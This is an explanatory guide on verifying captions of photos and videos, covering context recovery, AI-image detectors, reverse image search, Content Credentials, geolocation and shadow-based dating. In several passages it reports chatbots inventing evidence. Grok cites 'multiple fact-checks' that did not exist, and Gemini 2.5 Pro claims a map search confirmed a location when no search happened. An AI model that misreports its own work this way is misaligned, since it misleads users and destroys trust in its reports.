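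The true context also remains useful when a new false caption appears. Tonglet and colleagues asked six students to judge new captions for 30 images, before and after seeing the output of an automated checker. Three of the students saw the full context predicted by the COVE method, and their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. The other three saw explanations from SNIFFER, a system that points out what is wrong with one specific caption, and their accuracy rose from 38.9% to 60.0%. The study was small and used only images for which COVE had predicted at least six of its seven context items, so it shows that a good context helps but doesn't measure how often COVE finds one.

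COVE works in six steps, with the first three running in parallel:

1. It runs a reverse image search and collects captions from pages that contain the image. It also searches for images using the caption under review.
2. It looks for people, products and landmarks with Wikipedia pages, and keeps those that resemble what is in the picture.
3. A vision-language model describes the whole image, the people in it and individual objects.
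4. A language model uses this evidence to answer seven questions, covering the source, date, place, motive, people, things and event. It answers "unknown" if the evidence doesn't contain the answer.
5. If the date or place is missing, the model writes up to three questions that might help and looks for answers in Wikipedia. This is how it could date a picture of a coronation.
6. A model that sees only the predicted context, not the image, compares it with the caption and gives a verdict.

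An assistant shouldn't copy COVE's shortcut of accepting a caption immediately if a page found by the image search has exactly the same wording. The shortcut makes sense for a test set built from news archives, but on social media it would approve any false caption that enough people had copied. COVE's seven questions also leave out scale and cause, so an assistant has to check those separately.

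### How much the correct context helps

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE on 624 real-world images from 5Pils, each with one true and one false caption. COVE judged 58.2% of the captions correctly when it used the context it had predicted, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 95.9% when it was given the correct context.

| Context given to the model | All captions judged correctly | True captions accepted | False captions rejected |
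|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by COVE | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| Correct context supplied | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the true captions. When COVE relied on the context it had recovered itself, it rejected two-thirds of these, because a wrong or missing date made an accurate caption look false. But GPT-4 had written the true captions from the same facts the researchers later supplied as the correct context, so a near-perfect match was to be expected. The gain was only about nine percentage points on the false captions, which were real ones that fact-checkers had debunked. The 95.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

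The error analysis is more direct evidence that the main difficulty is recovering the context. In a sample of COVE's results on these images, wrong context caused 57.1% of the errors and missing context another 36.9%. The model had enough correct context and still reached the wrong verdict in only 1.2% of the errors. Many of the wrong details came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, especially for pictures from Africa and South Asia.

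Geng and colleagues later found a similar pattern with claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, most of them false. Giving GPT-4o mini the correct context raised its F1 score from 71.9% to 88.9%. With context it had predicted itself, it scored only 73.7%, lower than the 77.6% it got from reading the web evidence directly. A short summary can lose useful details, and a mistake in it looks as certain as a fact. DEFAME, which runs its own searches without first filling in a context form, scored 86.6%.

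The results therefore support finding the true context first, but not reducing it to seven short answers and discarding the evidence. An assistant should keep the source page next to each answer, leave unknown items blank and reread the pages before giving a verdict. *RW-Post* (2026) uses a similar order in its prompts, which have a model summarise an evidence image and its accompanying text before comparing dates, places and people with the claim.

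All these scores come from older or smaller models. COVE used Llama 3 8B and LlavaNext, and for the real-world images it read only the titles of the web pages, ignoring their publication dates. When Geng and colleagues compared it with general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat COVE on all seven context items, though GPT-4o mini did worse than COVE on place, motive, people and event. Today's assistants should do much better, but they still have to find the date before they can compare it with the caption, so search is likely to remain the harder part.

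### Why an AI-image detector can't settle a caption

An AI-image detector looks for traces of generation or editing in a picture. For a real picture with a false caption, the correct result is "authentic", just as it would be if the caption were true. A result of "AI-generated" doesn't show whether the caption is true either. *EviScene* (2026) includes this caution in its prompt to a model, which says that signs of AI or editing do not by themselves prove a fact true or false.

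Adding a detector to a fact-checking system can even make it worse. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on two sets of image-and-text claims. MMFakeBench consists mostly of misleading text and mismatched captions, while DGM4 has more edited images. The researchers also built a system that searches for evidence and has two AI agents argue over it before a third gives a verdict. They ran it with and without a detector's result among the evidence.

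| System | F1 on MMFakeBench | F1 on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 0.26–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Evidence system with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Evidence system without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Sagar and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector often returning "real" for a false claim, either because nobody has altered the picture or because the alteration is too subtle to detect. The system then gives too little weight to evidence against the claim. In one case a detector missed a face swap, and the system stopped examining the image early and accepted the claim. The study covers only one fact-checking system and gives no margins of error, so a better design might use a detector without being misled. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat a detector's result as evidence for a caption.

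Detectors can also misjudge whether a photo is authentic. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of five tools on 15 authentic photos related to the US-Iran war. The tools labelled the photos AI-generated 13.33% of the time. ScamAI mislabelled six photos, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine mislabelled none. But Sightengine also flagged only five of 15 photos that NewsGuard had heavily altered with AI, so its clean record on real photos is partly due to how rarely it flags any photo.

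Fifteen photos are too few to rank the tools reliably, and NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each. Even so, at least one tool gave a different result from the others on 35 of the 45 images in the full test, which also included lightly edited versions. Company executives told NewsGuard that low resolution, resizing and compression can make real photos look artificial. Pictures on social media are often affected by all three, which is another reason to ask the user for a better copy.

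An assistant can still run a detector when it doubts that a camera recorded the scene, but it should use the result only to judge authenticity, and alongside other evidence. During the war, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. The detector Hive gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and users shared the result as proof that he was dead. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently misled the detector. Blachez and colleagues report that comparing the video with other pictures of the café confirmed that it was real.

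## Finding earlier copies and the original source

On June 22, 2025, after the United States bombed Iran, an X user posted a video of crowds and wrote that mass protests against the attack had erupted across America. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2025) found that someone had uploaded the video on June 14, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump. The video was online before the attack, so the caption is false wherever the video was filmed. Whether a search finds an earlier copy like this depends partly on how the search engine compares images.

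### How an engine recognises a picture

Reverse image search engines match fingerprints made from the picture itself. TinEye, for example, ignores file names and metadata, and can find cropped, edited or resized copies. It doesn't usually return a different picture of the same subject.

*MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training AI models, gives the steps for a common fingerprint called pHash:

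1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which breaks the picture down into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
3. Keep only the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each number above the median of the 64, and 0 for each number below it.

The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their 64-bit strings differ. In MONET's examples, pictures that differ at two positions look identical, and those that differ at four are still copies with slight changes in resolution or colour. Allowing more differences starts to let in unrelated pictures with a similar layout. Compression and resizing hardly affect the fingerprint, because they mostly change fine detail. Flipping or cropping a picture moves its broad areas of light and dark, which changes the fingerprint.

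Embeddings cope better with cropping than fingerprints do. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Some networks learn to recognise altered copies of one picture, while others respond more to the subject. *PIXELMOD* (2024), a system for finding copies of misleading images on Twitter, used fingerprints partly because embeddings based on meaning can match pictures that look quite different. Someone checking the caption on a photo of a flooded street could therefore get a match to a photo of a different flooded street.

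*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared fingerprints and embeddings on a collection of 98,985 images. When pictures were cropped to 70% of their width and height, PDQ, a fingerprint developed by Meta, never ranked the original first. Embeddings from the general-purpose model DINOv2 ranked it first 91% of the time, and those from SSCD, a network trained to detect copies, 98% of the time. When the picture was placed inside a screenshot template, the best method found the original only 18% of the time, and the fingerprints never did. These figures come from openly available methods and mostly product photos, so they don't measure how well Google Lens or TinEye works, but they show which alterations to undo before searching.

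Searching a larger index also produces more false matches. If a method wrongly matches two unrelated pictures with probability p, a search of N pictures returns N × p false matches on average. At one error in ten million comparisons, a search of ten million pictures would return about one false match. A public search engine covers far more pictures than that, so an assistant has to look at each match before relying on it.

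A text description is a poor substitute for the image because it leaves out most of what distinguishes one picture from another, as the Tow Center's test showed. But words can still help to find candidates, especially for video. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos, mostly by editing real footage, and measured how often a search found the source. Google Lens, given 16 frames from each video, found it in 26% of cases. The best system using text searches found it in 60%, while examining at most six candidate videos per case. One likely reason is that image search engines index few of the frames inside a video. The text-based system also compared frames from each candidate with the misleading video before accepting it. An assistant should likewise search for candidates using names, places and visible text, then compare the images to decide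 whether they match.

### Searching for a video

Most image search engines accept only still pictures, so an assistant has to choose what to search for.

1. **Choose key frames.** Take a sharp frame from each distinct shot, preferably one with a sign, a landmark or an unusual object. Lead Stories' *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos* (2026) recommends searching for the first frame. That is a good start, because some sites use it as the preview picture, but a reposted clip may begin at a different point.
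2. **Crop out overlays.** Remove borders, added captions, emojis and the frame of the app in a screenshot. If a logo or username is visible, note it first, because it may lead to the source.
3. **Try a mirrored version.** People sometimes flip a clip, and some fingerprints can't match a flipped copy. Backwards lettering is an obvious sign, but a frame without text may need searching both ways.
4. **Use several engines.** Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, journalists at BBC Verify, explained in October 2025 that their team uses several engines for every search, and searches for several frames if it is checking a video. Yandex, for example, is very good at finding pictures posted in Russia.
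5. **Look for the oldest result.** Sort by date if the engine allows it. *T^2Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that uses TinEye to find when an image first appeared. The oldest result is only the oldest one in the index, and the picture may have been online for some time before the engine found it.
6. **Open the pages.** Check that the page contains the same picture, when it was published there, and what the publisher wrote about it.

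Automated systems often cut the last two steps short. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) collected up to 30 Google Lens results for each image. Many of the pages blocked automated access and came back empty, notably those on Facebook and Instagram, where many clips first appear. The system then kept the first nine of the rest, which keeps the prompt short but could discard the oldest copy. If an assistant can't open a promising result, it should give the user the link and explain why. It should also treat the access failure as a limitation that supports neither verdict, as *EviScene* instructs its model to do.

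Yu and colleagues' system did best with a limit of six rounds of searching. Beyond that, irrelevant results began to mislead it. Sometimes each new query stayed close to the same wrong idea. After two or three such searches, trying a different frame or searching in another language is probably more useful than rewording the query.

### What the publication date proves

A recording has to exist before anyone can publish it, so each dated copy gives a latest possible date for the recording but not an earliest one.

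| What the search finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| A copy published before the claimed event | The footage can't show the event, so the caption is false |
| A copy published after the event began | Someone recorded the footage before that copy appeared, but it may still be older than the event |
| No other copy | The footage may be new, or it may be old and missing from the index |
| A different recording of a similar scene | Nothing about when or where this footage was recorded |

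The first row applies only if both copies show the same recording and the earlier date is reliable. A site can add a new picture to an old article, or show today's picture in the sidebar of a page from 2019. A copy saved by a web archive at the time is better evidence than the date printed on the page. Time zones also matter if the copy appeared within hours of the event. They don't matter for the "No Kings" video, because even the later of two known upload dates is a week before the post on X. Lazor (2025), in *‘No Kings’ protest video falsely described as showing US demonstrations against Iran*, lists Instagram posts from June 15, a day after the upload PolitiFact mentions elsewhere.

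An earlier copy may disprove only part of the caption. In October 2025, days after Hamas carried out public executions in Gaza City, an X user posted a video of masked men beating and shooting a bound man, with the words "This is Gaza. This is Hamas." BBC Verify searched for one frame and found the clip in an X post from October 3, 2024. The clip therefore couldn't show the recent violence, though the timing of the new post implied that it did. The BBC couldn't identify the victim or the gunmen, but BBC Arabic journalists thought the accents suggested they were from Gaza. An assistant should tell the user that the clip is at least a year old and that the claim about Hamas remains unconfirmed.

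An empty search is weaker evidence that a clip is new than people tend to assume. Suppose that half the clips users ask about are old ones that were already online, and that a search finds an earlier copy of an old clip with probability q. After an empty search, the chance that the clip is old is (1 − q) / (2 − q). The search engine that Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych used found pages for about 66% of images known to have earlier copies. At that rate, an empty search lowers the chance from 50% to 25%. At the 26% that Yu and colleagues measured for Google Lens on edited videos, it lowers the chance only to about 43%. The 50% starting figure is invented, and the real one will vary from case to case, but a single empty search still leaves a substantial chance that the footage is old. It is also no evidence that a picture is AI-generated, since a new photo and a new fake would both be missing from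 the index.

A reverse image search alone can't confirm that a video is new because, as Copeland and colleagues point out, old footage may be missing from the results or may never have appeared online before. Yet elsewhere on the same page, the BBC team says a search "confirmed" that a video of an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant was new. That conclusion was still well supported, because the team matched a building in the video with satellite imagery of the plant and local authorities had acknowledged the fire.

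The last row of the table covers a mistake that is easy to make because dense crowds in central London look much alike. In September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police shared a video of the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally. Grok and some X users misidentified it as a 2020 anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) found that it showed the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue on September 13, 2025.

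An assistant should establish that two pictures come from the same recording by comparing details that are unlikely to recur, such as one person's raised arm, a half-open window or the position of a passing car. *RW-Post* makes this comparison a separate step, in which a model looks for "nearly identical composition, contents, and configuration". Even a close match can mislead when the pictures come from a fixed traffic camera, which records almost the same view every day, or from two photographers standing side by side. With video, it helps to check that the same movements happen in the same order.

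### Tracing the first uploader

The oldest copy a search finds may itself be a repost. Lead Stories warns that a clip may have started on an account that posts satire or AI-generated work. An assistant should use any credit, username or logo in the oldest copies to find the account they came from, then look for the earliest post of the clip there. A longer or sharper version is more likely to be the original, since copying usually shortens a clip or reduces its quality.

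A credit from a news agency is good evidence if it appears on the agency's own page with the photographer's name, the date and a description. A credit under a repost is only a lead, because anyone can type one. The first publisher may also know more about a photo than it printed. In June 2025, Grok wrongly suggested that a photo of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles came from Afghanistan in 2021, and ChatGPT gave the same origin. The photo had first appeared in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the newspaper had obtained it exclusively and verified it. Finding the *Chronicle*'s page would have given users a named organisation that could explain where the photo came from.

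When a clip comes from an ordinary user, other footage on the account can help show whether that person filmed it. Someone who was there may also have posted the minutes before and after, or the same street from a few steps away. An account that posts viral clips from a different country every day probably found this one somewhere else. Investigators can also contact the uploader, and an assistant that can't do so can tell the user whom to ask.

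The best confirmation is often someone else's recording of the same moment from another position. It is much stronger evidence than another copy of the first recording, because two people would have to be wrong or dishonest in matching ways. But the second recording also needs a reliable origin.

Copies of one recording count as one source. If forty accounts post a clip with the same caption, the rest may have copied the first. News sites that embed the same post also count as one source, as do chatbots that rely on the same web page. An assistant should ask where each source got its information and count only the separate origins. Many people failed to do this during the "No Kings" protests of October 2025.

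### The MSNBC protest footage

On October 18, 2025, the US broadcaster MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large "No Kings" crowd on Boston Common. The next day an X account accused it of passing off a 2017 video as live. Senator Ted Cruz also wrote that Democrats were sharing an old video.

Many of these posts included a screenshot of a Community Note. According to Copeland and colleagues, the note was only a proposal, written by an "experimental AI contributor" and waiting for users to rate it. X had not approved it. The note attributed the video to a 2017 protest in Boston and linked to three pages, none of which supported this. Grok repeated the claim many times, apparently because of the note, and people then shared screenshots of Grok's answers alongside the note as further proof. There was no evidence that the note, Grok's answers or the senator's post traced back to an actual video from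 2017, although together they looked like three sources. That's Nonsense adds that Grok referred to "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

A claim that footage is old needs checking like any other caption. When a clip of a protest on October 18, 2025 was said to be from 2017, the obvious evidence for that claim would have been a copy from before the protest. BBC Verify searched for several frames and found only later copies. This was consistent with the footage being new but didn't prove it, so the team also compared the clip with local television coverage and found the same signs, tent and stage.

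PolitiFact (2025) used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had shown the footage at around 11:35 a.m. on October 18. It also found similar aerial views from that day on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire. Thompson (2025), in *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, found that one of the Boston stations had shown its pictures live 20 minutes before MSNBC. To test the claim that the footage was from 2017, Thompson looked up aerial footage of a Boston protest in August of that year and saw that the crowd had gathered in a different part of the park.

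MSNBC's publicist also told Thompson that the footage was from October 18. That statement has some value, but MSNBC was the organisation accused, so the other stations' pictures are better evidence. PolitiFact doesn't report whether each local station had its own camera in the air, so those pictures may come from fewer sources than they seem to. CNN showed similar footage but credited it to one of the Boston stations, so it isn't independent evidence.

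Grok eventually corrected itself, and began citing BBC Verify after a member of its team posted on X. An assistant could have avoided the error by reading the note's status and opening its three links. A note can suggest what to search for whether or not it is approved, but the evidence is in the pages it links to.

### Metadata and Content Credentials

If the user has the original file, its metadata may contain the answers to some of these questions, as well as the make and model of the device. But the recorded time depends on the device's clock, some editing programs overwrite the original date, and anyone can alter the fields with free software. Metadata that agrees with the caption is therefore only modest support for it, and a conflict between them is a reason to investigate further, since the cause may be a wrongly set clock.

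Content Credentials are digitally signed, which makes tampering easier to detect. Under the C2PA standard, which they follow, a camera, editing program or publisher signs the record, and software can then check who signed it and whether anyone has since altered the record or the file. The record may give the time and place, name the device and list the edits.

This protection works only if the file is unchanged. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that resizing, re-encoding, taking a screenshot or uploading to a platform can remove the record or make it invalid. Most real pictures on social media will therefore lack a record, so a missing one is no reason for suspicion.

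C2PA also lets a service recover a lost record by using an invisible watermark in the picture or by looking up the picture's fingerprint in a database. In tests on altered copies, the two methods together recovered 69% of images. Both can also make false matches, which would attach one picture's history to another. For example, the built-in detector of TrustMark, an openly available watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend checking for the specific mark that the record should have. An assistant should also compare the recovered record's picture with the one in hand.

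A valid signature doesn't show that a caption is true, because the caption is usually outside the signed file. Someone could post a properly signed photo of a 2024 flood as if it showed a flood from this week. The signed date would then help disprove the caption. If the date matched, it would support the claim about when the photo was taken, but the user would still need evidence of which event it showed. Signed content can also be misleading, since a publisher can sign its own mistaken description and a camera can sign a photo of a screen.

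Marks that indicate AI use need similar care, because AI may have edited a photo of a real scene. In late 2026, people noticed an AI watermark in a photo of US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found that the scene was real and that someone had used a digital tool to obscure parts of the picture for the family's privacy. A version without the AI edit became available later. Such cases may become more common because, since December 2, 2026, the EU has required even AI systems released before that August to mark images they generate or manipulate.

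### Which searches help most

An assistant with limited time has to decide whether to search for the caption, the picture or both. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *XFACTA*, using posts from X. Their full dataset contains 1,200 true posts from news organisations and 1,200 false ones that BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged. For this experiment they used 240 posts, half of them true, and gave the model one kind of evidence at a time. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o judged correctly.

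| Evidence given to GPT-4o | All posts | True posts | False posts | Miscaptioned posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Web text found by searching for the caption | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Images found by searching for the caption | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Web text found by searching for the picture | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| Web text found with questions the model wrote | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 60.4 |

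Xiao and colleagues conclude that searching for the picture helps most with miscaptioned posts, but the percentages alone don't show this. GPT-4o scored highest on these posts when it had no evidence, because it tended to call posts false when in doubt, and it also rejected almost half of the true ones. Searching for the picture scored slightly lower than using the caption to find images. The percentages for miscaptioned posts fit a sample of 48, so the difference between those two methods is probably a single post.

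Their conclusion is based instead on reading the results and on the model's stated confidence. Searching for the picture led to pages that contained that exact image, often with text explaining where it came from. Searching for the caption returned loosely related images that the model could compare only in general terms. The model was also more confident after searching for the picture (85.2 out of 100, against 81.0), but higher confidence is weak evidence without better accuracy. This experiment doesn't prove the explanation, though it is plausible and consistent with how fact-checkers work.

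Searching only for the caption gave the best overall result and was excellent for true posts, but accuracy on miscaptioned posts fell from 93.8% to 77.1%. The web pages often confirmed that the event had happened, and the model then accepted a picture from somewhere else. Model-generated questions did even worse because they often missed the reason the post was false.

Xiao and colleagues therefore combined text from the caption and picture searches, and removed untrustworthy sites. When GPT-4o examined each kind of evidence separately before reaching a verdict, it judged 91.3% of the 240 posts correctly, and about 89% of a larger test set. This stricter method also rejected some true news posts because the outlet had illustrated them with a picture from another event. Xiao and colleagues consider this beneficial, but it would be more accurate to tell a user that the story is true and the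 picture comes from an earlier event.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may have different habits when it lacks evidence, but it would still need both searches.

### Looking for an earlier fact check

People reuse the same pictures, so a fact-checker may already have found the source. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for earlier fact-checks in the Database of Known Fakes. The tool is part of the Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. One search compares the post's text with debunked claims, and another compares its images. The image search is especially useful for miscaptioned media because it can find an old photo even when the caption is completely new.

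An assistant that finds an earlier fact check of the same photo should read the article, not just copy its verdict. A fact check from 2023 may show that a photo didn't come from Ukraine, while the new caption places it in Gaza. The old verdict doesn't apply to the new claim, but the article may identify where the photo came from, and the photo must have been taken before the article was published.

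Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests how much a good match can help. In a study led by Matthew DeVerna, 15 models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, choosing from six labels that run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without web search or supplied evidence, the models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. (This measure averages performance across the labels, and 1 is perfect.) Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's had trouble finding useful information. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for the same set-up without the summaries.

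Most of that gain probably came from the models having access to the answer. PolitiFact supplied both the ratings and the articles, so the database would usually have included a summary of the fact check that produced the correct label. The result shows that models can use a relevant fact check when they get one, but not how well they would judge a new claim. The study also used written claims rather than pictures.

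A report in the AI Incident Database describes how Grok handled two photos during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. Grok correctly traced a photo of bricks that people had linked to the protests to a Malaysian building supplier, citing Community Notes and fact-checkers, but it got a newly published photo of the National Guard wrong. An assistant should search for fact checks early because a good one can save most of the work, but finding none doesn't make the caption any more likely to be true.

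## Working out where and when the footage was recorded

An assistant usually can't find an earlier copy or fact check of a newly published photo, so it has to compare what the photo shows with maps, weather records and the position of the sun. People have long checked captions this way. In 1906 the explorer Frederick Cook claimed to be the first person to climb Denali, in Alaska, and offered as proof a photo that he said showed the summit. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) recount in *GeoRC* that matching the photo to a different mountain later helped to discredit him.

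The contents of footage, unlike the date of a published copy, can show where it was recorded and the earliest date it could have been recorded. A caption that names a place gives the checker somewhere to start, and checking one street takes far less effort than searching the world. But the checker may also be tempted to accept the first resemblance to that place.

### Narrowing down the place

Radu Casapu is a world champion at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where Google Street View images were taken. He starts with infrastructure, such as roads and electricity poles, because it is often the same throughout a country, then looks at vegetation, landscape and architecture. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he located one image. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees like eucalyptus suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The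 signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia.

An assistant can work in a similar way:

1. **List the clues before naming a place.** Zoom in on small and distant details. Talreja and colleagues found that leading models missed the snow poles and dashed edge lines from which an expert recognised Norway.
2. **Note everywhere each clue occurs.** One of the experts wrote that short bollards with a black cap are found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, took a roadside post as proof of Germany when the photo came from Czechia.
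3. **Rank the clues by how few places they fit.** A legible street name might fit a dozen towns, while a blue sky fits almost anywhere.
4. **Keep at least two rival places.** For each, write down what else should be visible if it is the right one.
5. **Look for a detail that separates the rivals**, as the signposts did for Spain and Portugal.

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rough version of this ranking. Its agent scores how easy a photo will be to locate, starting from 50 points and adding 30 for a landmark, up to 20 for readable text, 15 for distinctive architecture and up to 10 for context such as vehicles and clothing. The numbers come from watching how people solve these puzzles and nobody has measured them, but the order is sensible. Clothes, flags, cars and packaging all move between places, which is how a "Venice Beach" shirt misled Grok in Valencia. Text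 can mislead too, since a restaurant may be named after a city on another continent.

Considering rival locations matters because models often stick with their first guess. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models revised their guesses while exploring Street View. The guesses moved steadily closer to the correct city in rounds where the model ended up naming it, but hardly improved in the other rounds, however much the model explored. The paper treats this as confirmation bias, although some of the difference is inevitable when rounds are grouped by their outcome.

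Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a more direct example of the problem. When given a photo of a pub in Cape Town, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known "Stags Head" in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, while Opus became confused and answered Melbourne.

### Confirming the place

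Everything so far only suggests a place. To confirm it, an assistant has to match fixed features in the footage, such as rooflines, road junctions, bridges, hills and permanent signs, with maps, satellite images or street-level photos of that exact spot.

The features must also be in the right positions. Bellingcat tested chatbots with a photo of a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. Many models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel, but that wheel stands on a pier, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

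Objects that line up in the footage can help show where the camera was. If a church tower appears directly behind the corner of a bank, the camera must be somewhere on the line that runs from the tower through that corner. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two cross. The assistant can then check whether everything else visible from that point is in the picture, in the right order from left to right. If the order is exactly reversed, someone may have flipped the clip.

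One clear mismatch between permanent features in the footage and in a map image is enough to reject a place, provided the map image is from about the time of the recording. A tower missing from the footage proves little if it was built later. In a war zone, the reference images may show streets that no longer exist, so junctions and hills are safer to match than buildings.

The match has to come from an actual map search. Talreja and colleagues found models citing Google Maps searches when they had no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a map search "confirms this exact location" in a Ukrainian village. The photo was from Ukraine, but no search had taken place. James Hays, who worked on the study, told Georgia Tech that models seem to recognise a country first and then look for evidence, some of it invented. An assistant should therefore link to the map or street image it used and list the matching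 features.

Stopping at a likely location takes almost no effort, but it leaves the claim about the place unconfirmed. Fully matching the footage to street images can take dozens of tool calls and still fail where there are no such images. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoGuesser Bench* that Street View coverage is scarce or absent in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. If the caption names only a country, a road sign may be enough to reject it, so the assistant can save the detailed search for captions that quick checks don't rule out.

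### Working out the date

Where possible, an assistant should work out where the footage was recorded before working out when, because brightness, shadows and seasonal changes all depend on location (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025, *GT-Loc*). Bare trees under a low sun could mean January in Poland or July in southern Argentina.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
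| Building works, demolished buildings, changed road layouts | The recording is later than one change and earlier than another | The reference images may be years old |
| Vehicles and number plates | An earliest year, from the newest model or plate | Old cars stay on the road, so they set no latest year |
| Posters, shop names, screens | A rough period, sometimes an exact day | Posters stay up after the event |
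| Foliage, snow, crops | The season | The year remains unknown |
| Weather records | Days when the weather was clearly different | A local shower can miss the weather station |
| Shadows | Combinations of place, date and time that are impossible | The same shadows return every year |

The first three kinds of evidence are the most useful against recycled footage because they can distinguish one year from another. If a clip captioned as being from this week shows a building that came down in 2023, the caption is false. Finding such a change may require searching years of satellite images or old street photos, so it makes sense to start with the buildings nearest the camera.

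Weather is quick to check. If records show a heatwave at the claimed place and time, snow on the ground in the footage contradicts the claim. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If it rained on ten days that month, a wet street fits all ten, as well as wet days in any other year.

The assistant should then check that its answers agree with one another. In *TimeSpot*, Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) found models giving contradictory combinations of place, month and season. If a model answers "July", "winter" and "Canada", at least one answer is wrong, and the model can detect this without another search.

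### A shadow calculation

In one of Full Fact's tests, ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. Suppose a clip recorded in early March could show either city. Glasgow is at about 56 degrees north and Tel Aviv at about 32, so the shadows in the clip could help tell them apart.

At solar noon, when the sun is highest, its height above the horizon in these two cities is:

height = 90° − latitude + declination

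The declination is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, and around March 9 it is about −4.5°. The noon sun is therefore about 29.5° above the horizon in Glasgow and 53.5° in Tel Aviv. The length of a person's shadow on flat ground is their height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. For someone 1.8 m tall, the shortest shadow of the day is about 3.2 m in Glasgow and 1.3 m in Tel Aviv.

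| Shadow of a 1.8 m person | Glasgow | Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Impossible | About 2 hours 10 minutes before or after solar noon |
| 4 m | About 2 hours 5 minutes before or after solar noon | About 3 hours 50 minutes before or after solar noon |

A 2 m shadow rules out Glasgow, because the sun never gets high enough there on that date to cast one that short. A 4 m shadow is possible in both cities, since it occurs twice a day in each. A shadow shorter than a place's noon minimum rules out that place, but a longer one is usually useful only if the time is also known.

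If a clock in the clip shows 3:40 p.m., the 4 m shadow can help distinguish Tel Aviv from Glasgow. Solar noon on that date is at about 11:50 a.m. in Tel Aviv and about 12:30 p.m. in Glasgow, so at 3:40 p.m. the shadow would be 4 m long in Tel Aviv but about 5.6 m long in Glasgow.

Shadows in a video can only be measured roughly, but the first result leaves plenty of room for error. A 2 m shadow would be possible in Glasgow only if the person were no more than about 1.13 m tall, the height of a young child, or if the ground rose away from the sun at about 22 degrees, which is steeper than almost any street. It is best to measure something upright whose base and whole shadow are visible, and to allow for perspective, because a shadow pointing towards or away from the camera looks shorter than it is.

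The calculation tests a place and a date together. From about April 10 to the start of September, a 2 m shadow is possible in Glasgow too. The sun also follows nearly the same path in early October as on March 9, and it repeats that path every year. So a shadow can rule out "Glasgow, this March", but it can't show whether a clip is from this March or last March.

An assistant should use code or a sun-position calculator instead of judging the light by eye. The calculation takes seconds, and the user can repeat it.

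### How well models find places

In 2023 Bellingcat gave Bing and Bard a photo along with its city and date, and asked for precise coordinates. GIJN reports that both needed extensive prompting to give even a halfway satisfactory answer. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, as saying that models had improved dramatically by April 2025. Higgins compared them to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster, though the cook still has to check the result.

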